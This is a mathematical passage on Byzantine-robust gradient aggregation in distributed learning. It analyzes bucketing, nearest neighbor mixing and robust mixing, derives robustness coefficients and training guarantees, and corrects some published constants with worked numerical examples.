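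The factor $d$ for CWMed arises because the proof bounds the variance of each coordinate by the variance of the whole vector, then adds up the $d$ bounds. Karimireddy and colleagues correctly suspected that the factor was an artifact of the proof.

The 2023 coefficients of Allouah and colleagues removed both limits, since they hold for any $f<n/2$ and in any dimension. The bound above extends them to buckets. This matters because some of the original experiments used buckets of two with 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine. The 2022 theorem did not cover Krum in those experiments because up to 5 of the 13 buckets, or 38%, were contaminated.

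The printed constant for GM also needs a correction. With $\delta_{\max}=1/2-\nu$, it is $c=1/(\nu(1/2-\nu))$, but the preceding line of the proof gives

$$c=\frac{1}{\nu^2(1/2-\nu)} .$$

The printed formula has a minimum value of 16, and the corrected formula has a minimum value of 54. The sharper calculation in the table, with $s=4$, corresponds to $c\approx17$ in the running case. CWTM without bucketing has $c=0.55$.

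### Unlucky shuffles

Allouah and colleagues object that all this holds only on average over shuffles. For any given shuffle, there are inputs for which bucketing does not reduce the variance, even if every worker is honest. If all the members of each bucket have the same vector, the bucket averages are those same vectors, so their variance is unchanged.

A single shuffle can even increase the error. In the running case, suppose 63 honest workers send 1, 32 send 0 and the five Byzantine workers send $-100$. Without bucketing, CWMed returns 1, and its squared error is 0.51 times the honest variance. Now take buckets of four, and suppose the shuffle puts each Byzantine vector with three ones, so that the other 48 ones fill 12 buckets and the 32 zeros fill eight. The 25 averages are then five negative numbers, eight zeros and 12 ones. CWMed returns 0, and its squared error is 1.97 times the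 honest variance, although its coefficient on the raw inputs is at most 1.11. With almost any other shuffle, CWMed would return 0.5 or 0.75, and its squared error would be at most 0.12 times the honest variance.

How much this matters depends on the number of workers. If 100 honest workers are split evenly between $-1$ and $+1$, only about one shuffle in $5\times10^{23}$ sorts them into buckets of five that each contain only one value. With 16 honest workers and buckets of two, one shuffle in 184 does so. If the split persisted, a run of 800 rounds, the length of Allouah and colleagues' runs on MNIST, would include about four such shuffles and many more that reduce the variance only slightly.

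Allouah and colleagues add that these rounds are the attackers' best opportunity. The server draws the shuffle after receiving the inputs, so attackers can't save their worst vectors for an unlucky round, but they can send such vectors in every round and wait. The shuffle's randomness also remains when workers compute exact gradients on all their data, which would remove sampling noise. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, with 2 Byzantine workers among 17, Allouah and colleagues tracked the error relative to the honest spread in each round. This ratio was larger and less stable with bucketing than with nearest neighbor mixing, their deterministic alternative, which averages each input with its nearest neighbors.

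They also state that a worst-case guarantee limits the bucket size to $\lfloor n/2f\rfloor$. This limit can be too high by one. In the running case it allows $s=10$, which leaves ten buckets, and the five contaminated ones are no longer a minority.

Bucketing is attractive for its speed as well as its guarantee in expectation. Shuffling and averaging take time proportional to $nd$, whereas nearest neighbor mixing compares all pairs of inputs and takes time of order $n^2d$. Bucketing also speeds up the rule that follows. With 100 workers, Krum needs 4,950 distances on the raw inputs but only 300 after bucketing in groups of four. For MDA, buckets of five reduce the number of subsets to search from 75 million to 15,504.

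Later methods use bucketing as a ready-made component. Gorbunov and colleagues combined buckets of two with CWMed in experiments with four honest workers and one Byzantine worker, so at most one of the three buckets was contaminated. Fedin and Gorbunov's training method accepts any agnostic robust aggregator, and their examples are bucketed Krum, GM and CWMed.

### When trimming leaves only the median

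Bucketing can't improve the worst case of CWTM, whose coefficient of $f/(n-2f)$ is already the smallest possible, even among randomized rules. In small systems, bucketing can do considerable harm.

With 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, buckets of two leave nine averages, one of which comes from a single vector. Up to four averages may be contaminated, so CWTM has to trim four from each end, which leaves only the median. Bucketed CWTM and bucketed CWMed are then the same rule, which is why Allouah and colleagues report identical results for the two on MNIST. With 2 Byzantine workers among 17, buckets of four leave five averages, and trimming two from each end again leaves the median. In the running case with $s=9$, CWTM averages the two middle values of 12, which is also the median.

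The following list shows how much error this can add. Of the 13 honest workers, 12 send 1 and one sends 0, while the four Byzantine workers send $-1{,}000$. CWTM on the raw inputs returns $8/9$, with a squared error of 0.016 times the honest variance, and that ratio cannot exceed $4/9$ on any list. With buckets of two, the four Byzantine vectors land in different buckets in 66% of shuffles. The median is then the lowest average among the buckets without Byzantine vectors, which is 0.5 or 0 unless the honest 0 is in a contaminated bucket. Averaged over all shuffles, the squared error is 1.57 times the honest variance, about 3.5 times the maximum for CWTM alone.

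## Strengthening a rule by nearest neighbor mixing

Nearest neighbor mixing (NNM) is a deterministic alternative to bucketing, so its guarantee holds for every list of inputs and does not depend on a lucky shuffle. Allouah and colleagues introduced it as a step that the server performs before it applies a rule $F$. For each input $x_i$, the server finds the set $N_i$ of the $n-f$ inputs nearest to $x_i$, counting $x_i$ itself, and averages them:

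$$y_i=\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j\in N_i}x_j .$$

Nearest neighbor mixing then applies $F$ to $y_1,\dots,y_n$. With 100 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, each $y_i$ is the average of the 95 inputs nearest to $x_i$. Any two of these averages share at least 90 inputs, so they lie close together.

Farhadkhani and colleagues had used a similar idea in networks without a server, where each honest machine averages the vectors nearest to its own. A server has no trusted vector of its own, so NNM averages around every input, including the Byzantine ones, and $F$ must then tolerate up to $f$ bad averages.

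The earlier list of 1, 2, 3, 4 and a Byzantine 100 shows the effect. Here $n-f=4$, and the four inputs nearest to any honest value are the four honest values, so mixing produces 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 27.25. The median of the mixed list is 2.5, which equals the honest mean, whereas the median of the raw inputs is 3.

If the Byzantine worker sends 4 instead, the mixed list is 2.5, 2.5, 3.25, 3.25 and 3.25. Mixing reduces the variance of the four honest entries from 1.25 to 0.14, but it also moves their mean from 2.5 to 2.875, because two of them now include the Byzantine 4 in place of the honest 1. The median is 3.25, and its squared error is 0.45 times the original honest variance, compared with 0.2 times without mixing. NNM can make the result worse on some lists, and a proof has to bound both the remaining variance and the shift of the mean.

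### The proof in three steps

**Averaging around any point.** Let $z$ be any vector, called the pivot, and let $N$ contain the $n-f$ inputs nearest to it. As in the exchange argument for MultiKrum, the set $A=N\setminus S$ of admitted outsiders and the set $D=S\setminus N$ of dropped honest inputs have the same size, at most $f$, and the common members cancel when we subtract the two averages. We can also subtract $z$ from every remaining vector, because equally many have a plus and a minus sign:

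$$\bar{x}_N-\bar{x}_S=\frac{1}{n-f}\Big[\sum_{j\in A}(x_j-z)-\sum_{j\in D}(x_j-z)\Big].$$

At most $2f$ vectors remain, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the squared length of the bracket is at most $2f$ times the sum of their squared lengths. The sum over $D$ is at most the sum over all of $S$. So is the sum over $A$, because no $n-f$ inputs are closer to $z$ in total than those in $N$. Therefore

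$$\|\bar{x}_N-\bar{x}_S\|^2\le\frac{4f}{n-f}\cdot\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j\in S}\|x_j-z\|^2 .$$

**Using honest inputs as pivots.** This bound is of little use if $z$ is far from the honest inputs, so set $z=x_i$ for an honest worker $i$. Then $\bar{x}_N$ is $y_i$. The average squared distance over all pairs in $S$ is $2V$, where $V$ is the honest variance, so averaging the bound over all honest $i$ gives

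$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\|y_i-\bar{x}_S\|^2\le\frac{8f}{n-f}\,V .$$

The left-hand side is the sum of the variance $V_y$ of the honest workers' mixed vectors and the squared bias $\|\bar{y}_S-\bar{x}_S\|^2$, where $\bar{y}_S$ is the mean of those vectors. A single inequality thus covers both problems from the example.

**Applying the base rule.** If $F$ is (f,κ)-robust, its output is within $\sqrt{\kappa V_y}$ of $\bar{y}_S$. The triangle inequality adds the bias, and Cauchy–Schwarz separates the two terms:

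$$\|F(y_1,\dots,y_n)-\bar{x}_S\|^2\le\Big(\sqrt{\kappa V_y}+\|\bar{y}_S-\bar{x}_S\|\Big)^2\le(\kappa+1)\Big(V_y+\|\bar{y}_S-\bar{x}_S\|^2\Big).$$

Combining this with the second step shows that NNM followed by $F$ is (f,κ′)-robust with

$$\kappa'=\frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1).$$

The factor $f$ comes from the first step, where at most $f$ of the $n-f$ averaged inputs can be the wrong ones. If $\kappa$ is at most some constant $C$, then $\kappa'$ is at most $16(C+1)f/n$. Krum, GM and CWMed have such a constant as long as $f/n$ is bounded away from $1/2$, so NNM makes all three order-optimal. NNM is deterministic, and the inequality holds for every list and every choice of $S$. NNM also outputs as many vectors as it receives, so it doesn't increase the Byzantine fraction in the base rule's input, as bucketing would.

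### What the bound gives in numbers

Order-optimality does not limit the constant, which is large here at 8. The table shows the formula applied to the coefficients from 2023 for 100 workers.

| Rule | $f=1$ | $f=5$ | $f=10$ | $f=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 6.06 | 6.33 | 6.75 | 8.00 |
| NNM, then Krum | 0.57 | 3.09 | 6.89 | 18.0 |
| GM | 4.08 | 4.46 | 5.06 | 7.11 |
| NNM, then GM | 0.41 | 2.30 | 5.39 | 16.2 |
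| CWTM | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 2.67 |
| NNM, then CWTM | 0.09 | 0.57 | 1.64 | 7.33 |

With one Byzantine worker, NNM divides Krum's proved coefficient by more than ten. With five it halves the coefficient, and with ten it raises it slightly. In general, the formula gives an improvement only if

$$\frac{8f}{n-f}<\frac{\kappa}{\kappa+1} .$$

The right-hand side is always below 1, so no base rule can benefit from this bound unless $n>9f$. For Krum and GM the limit is slightly stricter, just under one Byzantine worker in ten.

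The proved coefficient for CWTM gets worse at every Byzantine fraction. With its exact coefficient of $f/(n-2f)$, the formula simplifies to

$$\kappa'=\frac{8f}{n-2f},$$

which is eight times what CWTM achieves alone. Since no rule has a smaller coefficient than CWTM, this is also the best value that the formula can give for any base rule. In the running case it is 0.44.

These are all upper bounds, so the rise from 6.75 to 6.89 does not mean that NNM harms Krum. Allouah and colleagues report that NNM substantially improves CWTM in their experiments, even though CWTM is already order-optimal. They suspect that explaining this would require an average-case rather than a worst-case analysis.

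### How much of the constant is real

A lower bound supports that suspicion, using the same list as MultiKrum's lower bound, with five honest workers at $-1$, 90 at 0 and five Byzantine values just below 1. Mixing replaces each 0 and each Byzantine value with the average of the same 95 numbers, which are the 90 zeros and the five Byzantine values. After mixing, 95 of the 100 vectors are therefore identical, and every rule with a finite $\kappa$ must return their common value. MultiKrum returned the same value, so the squared error is again 0.22 times the honest variance.

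The same construction works for any $f<n/2$ and shows that NNM followed by any robust rule has

$$\kappa^\star\ge\frac{4f}{n-2f} .$$

This is four times CWTM's exact coefficient, so NNM makes CWTM worse in the worst case, and a better proof could not change that.

The upper bound, on the other hand, can come down. The first step of the proof replaces the dropped honest inputs $D$ by all of $S$, which is wasteful. Every member of $A$ is at least as close to the pivot as every member of $D$, so the squared error is at most $4f/(n-f)^2$ times the sum over $D$ alone. Let $D_i$ be the dropped set for the pivot $x_i$, and let $e_i=x_i-\bar{x}_S$. For any $t>0$,

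$$\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in D_i}\|x_j-x_i\|^2\le\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in D_i}\Big[(1+t)\|e_j\|^2+\Big(1+\frac1t\Big)\|e_i\|^2\Big].$$

The terms with $e_j$ add up to at most $(1+t)(n-f)^2V$. Each $e_i$ appears at most $f$ times, so the remaining terms add up to at most $(1+1/t)f(n-f)V$. With the best choice of $t$, the factor $8f/(n-f)$ in the second step becomes

$$\frac{4f}{n-f}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{f}{n-f}}\right)^2 ,$$

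or 0.32 instead of 0.42 in the running case. This is an improvement as long as fewer than about 14.6% of the workers are Byzantine. The example above shows that the factor cannot fall below $4f/(n-f)$, which is 0.21.

The next table combines this factor with the best coefficients derived earlier, for 100 workers, of which 5 are Byzantine. GM's entry is slightly lower than the formula gives because its proof uses distances from the original honest mean directly, without a separate term for the bias.

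| Rule | $\kappa^\star$ alone | $\kappa^\star$ after NNM |
|---|---|---|
| CWTM | 0.056 | 0.22 to 0.34 |
| MultiKrum, $m=95$ | 0.22 to 0.23 | 0.22 to 0.39 |
| CWMed | 1.07 to 1.11 | 0.22 to 0.67 |
| Krum, $n-f$ variant | 1.07 to 2.85 | 0.22 to 1.23 |
| GM | 1.07 to 4.46 | 0.22 to 1.42 |

NNM certainly improves CWMed here, since the two ranges do not overlap. The bounds do not show whether NNM helps Krum and GM with five Byzantine workers. With one Byzantine worker, it certainly helps both, because even the original formula gives at most 0.57 with NNM, while neither rule alone can have a coefficient below 0.98.

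One reason to put NNM before CWTM is that it can remove CWTM's error. In the earlier example with a million coordinates, five huge Byzantine vectors moved CWTM's output about 110 away from the honest mean. The 95 inputs nearest to each honest vector are exactly the honest ones, so NNM replaces every honest vector with the honest mean, and CWTM then returns that mean without error.

The same happens on any list where each honest vector is closer to all the other honest vectors than to any Byzantine one. To do damage, the attackers have to place their vectors within the honest spread, as they did in the example with zeros and $-1$s. The coefficient $\kappa^\star$ depends only on the most damaging list, so it doesn't reflect the attacks NNM defeats completely.

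### Cost

As noted earlier, NNM takes time of order $dn^2$. Allouah and colleagues compare this with the cost of the base rules:

| Method | Time per round, up to constants |
|---|---|
| NNM | $dn^2$ |
| Krum, MultiKrum | $dn^2$ |
| CWMed | $dn$ |
| CWTM | $dn\log n$ |
| GM, to accuracy $\epsilon$ | $dn+d\epsilon^{-2}$ |
| MDA | $dn^2+\binom nf n^2$ |

Putting NNM before CWMed or CWTM therefore multiplies the running time by roughly $n$. Putting it before Krum adds very little if the server forms only the mixed vector that Krum selects. The server can do this because the mixed vectors are averages of the inputs, so it can calculate all the distances between them from the inputs' inner products, in time of order $n^3$ whatever the dimension. NNM's running time grows only linearly in $d$, so it remains usable for models too large for the exact version of CAF, whose running time has a $d^3$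 term.

Allouah and colleagues suggest approximate nearest neighbor search to save time. Their proof needs only a small change to cover it, because it uses nearness only to show that the sum of squared distances to the chosen inputs is at most the sum over $S$. If an approximate search keeps the sum for the chosen inputs within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible, the constant 8 becomes $8+4\varepsilon$.

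### Robust mixing

In an appendix to their 2026 paper, Gaucher and colleagues turn the guarantee for NNM into a definition. A map $M$ that takes $n$ vectors to $n$ vectors is a robust mixing with contraction factor $\chi$ if, for every (f,κ)-robust rule $F$, applying $M$ and then $F$ is (f,κ′)-robust with

$$\kappa'=\chi\,(1+\kappa).$$

They write $\delta$ for this factor, which is unrelated to the Byzantine fraction. NNM is a robust mixing with $\chi=8f/(n-f)$.

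The definition makes it possible to borrow methods from networks without a server. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, study machines that exchange vectors only with their neighbors in a network. Each machine computes the differences between its own vector and its neighbors' vectors, combines them with a robust version of a weighted sum, and moves by the result. For vectors $z_i$ with weights $\omega_i$, a function $R$ is a $(b,\rho)$-robust summation if, whenever the weights outside a set $S$ total at most $b$,

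$$\Big\|R-\sum_{i\in S}\omega_iz_i\Big\|^2\le\rho\,b\sum_{i\in S}\omega_i\|z_i\|^2 .$$

A server can simulate one round of this process by treating each input as a machine connected to all the others, with every weight equal to $1/(n-f)$. Then $b=f/(n-f)$, and the second and third steps of the NNM proof still apply, with $\chi=2\rho f/(n-f)$. NNM is the case where the robust sum adds the $n-f$ shortest differences and drops the rest. The first step of the NNM proof shows that $\rho=4$ in this case.

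The new method, CS₊-RG, uses a clipped sum with $\rho=2$. It shortens the long differences instead of dropping them. The 2026 appendix lists these factors, together with the Byzantine fraction at which each formula reaches 1, which the appendix calls the breakdown:

| Mixing | $\chi$ | $\chi$ with 5 of 100 | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNM | $8f/(n-f)$ | 0.42 | 1/9 |
| CS₊-RG | $4f/(n-f)$ | 0.21 | 1/5 |
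| Any $(b,\rho)$-robust summation | $2\rho f/(n-f)$ | $0.105\rho$ | $1/(2\rho+1)$ |
| Limit for any method | not given | – | 1/3 |

On a server, the term "breakdown" overstates what happens beyond that fraction. The formula no longer guarantees that mixing brings the honest vectors closer to their mean, but the combined rule still has a finite coefficient for any $f<n/2$.

Clipping can halve the constant, as the Huber estimator's step described earlier shows. Suppose the server takes one such step from each input, with the clipping radius equal to the distance of the $2f$-th farthest input. Before division by $n-f$, the step's total error is at most the sum of the distances to up to $2f$ honest inputs. NNM may exclude up to $f$ honest inputs and include as many Byzantine ones at similar distances, so its bound is twice the sum of up to $f$ honest distances. Squaring these bounds and applying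 Cauchy–Schwarz gives a constant of $2f$ for clipping and $4f$ for NNM.

With $\chi=4f/(n-f)$, Krum's 2023 coefficient falls from 6.33 to 1.54 in the running case. With ten Byzantine workers, it falls from 6.75 to 3.44, whereas the formula for NNM gave a slight increase. Starting from Krum's sharper coefficient of 2.85 gives 0.81 with five Byzantine workers. Krum's coefficient without mixing cannot be below 1.07, so clipped mixing certainly improves Krum in this case, while the bounds for NNM don't settle whether NNM does.

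Gaucher and colleagues show for networks that each round of mixing brings the honest vectors closer together, but the shifts in their mean accumulate. In the running case with $\rho=2$, their bound implies that endless rounds bring all honest vectors to one point, at a squared distance of at most $0.72V$ from the original honest mean. Every robust rule then returns that point. This guarantee is better than that of one round followed by Krum, but worse than the $0.44V$ guaranteed by one round followed by CWMed.

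To save time, Gaucher and colleagues also suggest simulating a network with fewer connections, and say that little is lost if the network is well connected. The loss matters, however, when the server needs a coefficient of order $f/n$. Their general factor is $1-\gamma(1-\chi)$, where $\gamma$ measures how well connected the network is and equals 1 only when every pair of nodes is linked with equal weight. With $\gamma=0.8$, the factor is at least 0.2 even if no worker is Byzantine.

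### The smallest contraction factor

The 2026 appendix gives no lower bound on $\chi$, but CWTM's exact coefficient supplies one. Mixing followed by CWTM is itself an aggregation rule, so its coefficient is at least $f/(n-2f)$. Setting $\kappa=f/(n-2f)$ in the definition gives

$$\chi\Big(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\Big)\ge\frac{f}{n-2f},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\chi\ge\frac{f}{n-f} ,$$

or 0.053 in the running case. The published factor for CS₊-RG is four times this value and that for NNM is eight times.

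The server can attain the bound trivially by replacing every input with the trimmed mean of all the inputs. The base rule then receives 100 copies of one vector and has to return it, so the combined rule is CWTM whatever the base rule was. This method also fits the summation framework, since Gaucher and colleagues note that any (f,κ)-robust rule is also a robust summation. A small $\chi$ is therefore not a sufficient reason to prefer one mixing method to another.

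The trivial method has $\chi<1$ for every $f<n/2$, so the limit of one third in the table does not apply to a server. That limit comes from networks in which a Byzantine machine can send different vectors to different neighbors. Suppose a third of the machines are honest and hold 0, another third are honest and hold 1, and the Byzantine third report 0 to the first group and 1 to the second. Each honest group then sees two thirds of the network, itself included, reporting its own value, and must keep that value in case the remaining third is Byzantine. This attack is impossible with a server, which receives only one vector from each worker.

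## From a coefficient to a training guarantee

A robustness coefficient κ bounds the aggregation error in a single round. For gradient descent, a short proof turns this into a training guarantee, which bounds the size of the true gradient after many rounds.

### Summing one inequality over the rounds

Suppose that every honest worker computes its gradient on all its data, so there is no sampling noise. Write $g_t=\nabla\mathcal{L}_S(\theta_{t-1})$ for the gradient of the average honest loss and $R_t$ for the aggregate that the server computes. With learning rate $1/L$, completing the square in the earlier smoothness inequality gives

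$$\mathcal{L}_S(\theta_t)\le\mathcal{L}_S(\theta_{t-1}) +\frac{1}{2L}\Big(\|R_t-g_t\|^2-\|g_t\|^2\Big).$$

The loss therefore falls whenever the aggregation error is shorter than the gradient. The honest inputs are true gradients with variance at most $G^2$, so an (f,κ)-robust rule has $\|R_t-g_t\|^2\le\kappa G^2$. Rearranging gives

$$\|g_t\|^2\le\kappa G^2+2L\big(\mathcal{L}_S(\theta_{t-1})-\mathcal{L}_S(\theta_t)\big).$$

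When we average this over $T$ rounds, all the intermediate losses cancel. If $\ell_0$ is the gap between the initial loss and the lowest possible loss, then

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\|g_t\|^2\le\kappa G^2+\frac{2L\ell_0}{T}.$$

More rounds shrink the second term but not the first. In the running case, the first term is $0.056G^2$ for CWTM and $2.85G^2$ for Krum with the best proved coefficient. If $2L\ell_0=100G^2$, the second term falls to the size of the first after 1,800 rounds with CWTM and after 35 with Krum. Krum needs fewer rounds only because its bound levels off at a much larger error.

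The server still has to choose which parameters to keep, and it can't observe $g_t$. In the theorem of Allouah and colleagues, it returns the parameters $\hat\theta$ at which the aggregate was shortest, and the stated guarantee is

$$\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_S(\hat\theta)\|^2\le4\kappa G^2+\frac{4L\ell_0}{T}.$$

The last step of the proof wrongly treats the true gradient at $\hat\theta$ as equal to the aggregate there, but the two can differ by $\sqrt\kappa\,G$. Adding this difference with the triangle inequality raises the limit for large $T$ from $4\kappa G^2$ to $9\kappa G^2$.

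When $\kappa G^2=1$, the bound on the aggregation error cannot guarantee a squared gradient below 9. Suppose the loss is $\theta^2/2$ and training starts at $\theta=2.9$. An aggregate of 1.9 moves $\theta$ to 1, and aggregates of 2 and $-2$ then move it back and forth between 1 and $-1$. Every aggregate is off by exactly 1. The server returns the parameters from the round with the shortest aggregate, which is the first, so it returns 2.9, where the squared gradient is 8.41. This exceeds the theorem's stated bound, which is 8.2 after four rounds and approaches 4 as the number of rounds grows. If the server instead returns the parameters from a round picked at random, the expected squared gradient is the average over rounds, which is at most $\kappa G^2+2L\ell_0/T$.

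### Why κ should be of order f/n

No training algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below

$$\frac14\cdot\frac{f}{n-2f}\,G^2 ,$$

which is at least $\frac14\frac fn G^2$. Allouah and colleagues prove this with $n-f$ workers whose loss is $\frac12\|\theta\|^2$ and $f$ workers whose loss is $\frac12\|\theta-z\|^2$. If the second group is Byzantine, the honest loss is lowest at 0. If $f$ members of the first group are Byzantine instead, it is lowest at $\frac{f}{n-f}z$. They choose the length of $z$ so that the heterogeneity in the second case is exactly $G^2$, which puts the two minima at a squared distance of $\frac{f}{n-2f}G^2$. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so its answer is at least half that distance from one of the minima. For these losses, the gradient at a point is as long as the distance to the minimum.

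An algorithm that returned the midpoint would achieve this bound on the example, but gradient descent with a robust rule cannot. In the running case, 95 workers send the same gradient $\theta$ in every round, so any rule with a finite κ returns exactly $\theta$, and training moves toward 0. If five of those 95 are Byzantine, the squared gradient at 0 is $0.056G^2$. This equals $\kappa G^2$ for CWTM, so no other (f,κ)-robust rule can improve on CWTM's limit.

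A rule with κ of order $f/n$ therefore has a training error within a constant factor of the best possible. If κ stays near a constant, as it does for CWMed, GM and Krum without a step such as NNM, the guarantee does not improve as the Byzantine fraction shrinks.

### Sampling noise and momentum

Sampling noise from small batches can raise the expected honest variance to $G^2+\sigma^2$, which raises the bound on the squared aggregation error to $\kappa(G^2+\sigma^2)$. A small learning rate averages out ordinary noise over many rounds, but it does not help against attackers who hide in the noise and push in the same direction every round.

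The remedy is worker momentum. Each honest worker keeps a running average of its own gradients and sends that instead of the latest gradient:

$$m_t^{(i)}=\beta\,m_{t-1}^{(i)}+(1-\beta)\,g_t^{(i)},\qquad 0\le\beta<1 .$$

After many rounds, the noise variance in $m_t^{(i)}$ is at most $\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\sigma^2$. With $\beta=0.9$ this is $\sigma^2/19$, as if the worker had used a batch 19 times as large, and with $\beta=0.99$ it is $\sigma^2/199$. If $\sigma=10G$ in the running case, the bound on CWTM's squared error is $5.6G^2$ without momentum, $0.35G^2$ with $\beta=0.9$ and $0.08G^2$ with $\beta=0.99$.

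A drawback of a running average is that it contains gradients from earlier parameters. Farhadkhani and colleagues separate two effects: the drift of each honest momentum from the honest average, and the deviation of that average from the current true gradient. Raising $\beta$ reduces the drift but increases the deviation. They balance the two with $\beta=\sqrt{1-24\gamma L}$ and a learning rate $\gamma$ proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, so in longer runs the parameters move more slowly and the workers average over more rounds. Because the loss alone is not enough to track progress in this proof, they bound the sum of the loss and a multiple of the squared deviation.

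Their 2022 theorem covers workers with identical data. For an (f,λ)-resilient rule, the expected squared gradient at a randomly chosen round is of order

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac1T\Big(\frac{1}{n-f}+\lambda^2(n-f)\Big)} ,$$

apart from factors that depend on the loss and terms that vanish faster. This tends to zero for every $f<n/2$ and every finite λ, so with identical data a poor rule slows training but doesn't limit its final accuracy.

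In 2023 Allouah and colleagues extended the theorem to different data and replaced λ by κ. The expected squared gradient is now at most

$$36\,\kappa G^2+\text{a term of order }\sigma\sqrt{\frac1T\Big(\kappa+\frac{1}{n-f}\Big)} ,$$

plus terms that vanish faster. The quantity $\lambda^2(n-f)$ has become κ, in line with the earlier conversion $\kappa=2\lambda^2(n-f)$.

The constants are large. With CWTM in the running case, the part of the bound that never vanishes is $2G^2$, compared with $0.056G^2$ for full gradients. The noise term is 5.7 times what the same formula gives for $\kappa=0$, so it takes about 33 times as many rounds to shrink to a given size. These figures come from upper bounds, so actual training may be much faster.

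Momentum cannot reduce heterogeneity, because a worker with unusual data differs from the others in the same way every round. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* warns that different data also make the workers' momentums drift apart, which can break robust aggregation. The uniform bound $G^2$ limits this drift. Apart from noise, a worker's momentum differs from the honest average by a weighted average of past gradient differences, so by Jensen's inequality the variance of the honest workers' momentums is at most $G^2$. The warning is more relevant if the gradient differences were larger early in training, since momentum retains some of them.

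That paper applies momentum on the server instead, after aggregation. Its guarantee covers smooth non-convex losses and every $\beta \in [0, 1)$. Workers have nothing to store between rounds, which suits devices that participate only occasionally. But averaging after aggregation leaves the honest inputs as noisy as before, so malicious inputs are just as hard to distinguish from them.

### Heterogeneity that grows with the gradient

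All these bounds assume that one $G^2$ holds at every $\theta$, and this fails even for least-squares regression. In *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023), Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues give an example with two honest workers whose gradients are $\theta$ and 0. Their variance is $\theta^2/4$, which has no upper limit. The paper therefore uses a weaker assumption, (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity:

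$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)-\nabla\mathcal{L}_S(\theta)\|^2\le G^2+B^2\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_S(\theta)\|^2 .$$

The example satisfies this with $G=0$ and $B=1$, because the average gradient is $\theta/2$.

The same descent argument still works. The squared aggregation error is now at most $\kappa G^2+\kappa B^2\|g_t\|^2$, and moving the last term to the left-hand side gives

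$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\|g_t\|^2\le\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}+\frac{2L\ell_0}{(1-\kappa B^2)\,T},\qquad\text{provided that }\kappa B^2<1 .$$

If $\kappa B^2\ge1$, the permitted error can be as large as the gradient, so the loss is not guaranteed to fall. Below that threshold, heterogeneity raises the final error and slows convergence by the factor $1-\kappa B^2$. The paper leaves open whether every robust method must slow down in this way.

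The next table applies the best coefficients derived earlier to 100 workers, 5 of them Byzantine.

| Rule | κ at most | $B^2$ must be below | Limit on squared gradient if $B^2=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWTM | 0.056 | 18 | $0.056G^2$ |
| MultiKrum, $m=95$ | 0.234 | 4.3 | $0.25G^2$ |
| CWMed | 1.11 | 0.9 | $1.4G^2$ |
| Krum, $n-f$ variant | 2.85 | 0.35 | $6.6G^2$ |
| GM | 4.46 | 0.22 | $41G^2$ |

For $\kappa=f/(n-2f)$, the condition $\kappa B^2<1$ is the same as

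$$\frac fn<\frac{1}{2+B^2} .$$

*Robust Distributed Learning* proves that no algorithm can give any guarantee beyond this breakdown fraction. A simplified version of the construction shows why. Suppose 90 honest workers have flat losses and send zero gradients, while the other five honest workers send gradients that pull the model toward a point $z$. The variance of the honest gradients is 18 times the squared length of their mean, so $B^2=18$ and $G=0$. The five Byzantine workers send gradients that pull toward a different point $z'$. The server receives five gradients toward $z$, five toward $z'$ and 90 zeros, so it cannot tell which five are Byzantine. Because $z$ and $z'$ can be arbitrarily far apart, the error is unbounded. The full proof gives the 90 workers' losses a slight curvature so that it also covers strongly convex losses.

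Below the breakdown fraction, the paper's lower bound on the squared gradient is

$$\frac14\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2 .$$

Robust gradient descent with $\kappa=f/(n-2f)$ has an upper bound of four times this. The paper had no rule with that exact coefficient, which left a gap. NNM gave the right order of error but a lower breakdown fraction. CWTM's exact coefficient closes the gap, so plain CWTM tolerates every Byzantine fraction that any method can tolerate.

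How large is $B$ in practice? For convex honest losses, the paper derives valid constants from two properties of the losses. One is the largest smoothness constant $L_{\max}$ of any honest worker. The other is a constant $\mu$ for which the average loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality

$$2\mu\,(\mathcal{L}_S(\theta)-\min\mathcal{L}_S)\le\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_S(\theta)\|^2 .$$

Then $B^2=2L_{\max}/\mu-1$ is large enough, and $G^2$ is twice the average squared honest gradient at the minimum. With $L_{\max}/\mu=10$, this gives $B^2=19$ and a breakdown fraction of 1/21 (about 4.8%), just below the 5% in the running example. The true $B$ may be smaller, since the formula covers even the worst-case convex losses.

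In an experiment on MNIST, ten honest workers each held images of a single digit, and between one and nine Byzantine workers sent sign-flipped gradients. Training with NNM followed by CWTM, Krum, CWMed or GM failed to converge once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine. The paper attributes this failure to heterogeneity, and a breakdown fraction of one quarter corresponds to $B^2=2$. But NNM may be partly responsible, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. NNM followed by any robust rule has a coefficient of at least $4f/(n-2f)$, which is 2 when a quarter of the workers are Byzantine, so the training guarantee is already lost at $B^2=0.5$.

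On a least-squares task with 20 honest workers, the bound followed the shape of the measured error as the number of Byzantine workers rose, but it was far too high in absolute terms. When more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine, the bound exceeded the loss before training.

### Choosing the assumed number of Byzantine workers

So far $f$ has been known. In practice, the server has to build its rule for an assumed number $\hat f$. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) analyzes what happens when that number is wrong.

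A rule built for $\hat f\ge f$ keeps its certificate, but caution has a cost. The earlier list of zeros and ones shows how much, this time with $\hat f$ ones. The rule must still return 0, but suppose that only $f$ workers are Byzantine and that all of them sent 0. The ones then make up a fraction $\hat f/(n-f)$ of the honest inputs, and the same calculation as before gives

$$\kappa\ge\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f} .$$

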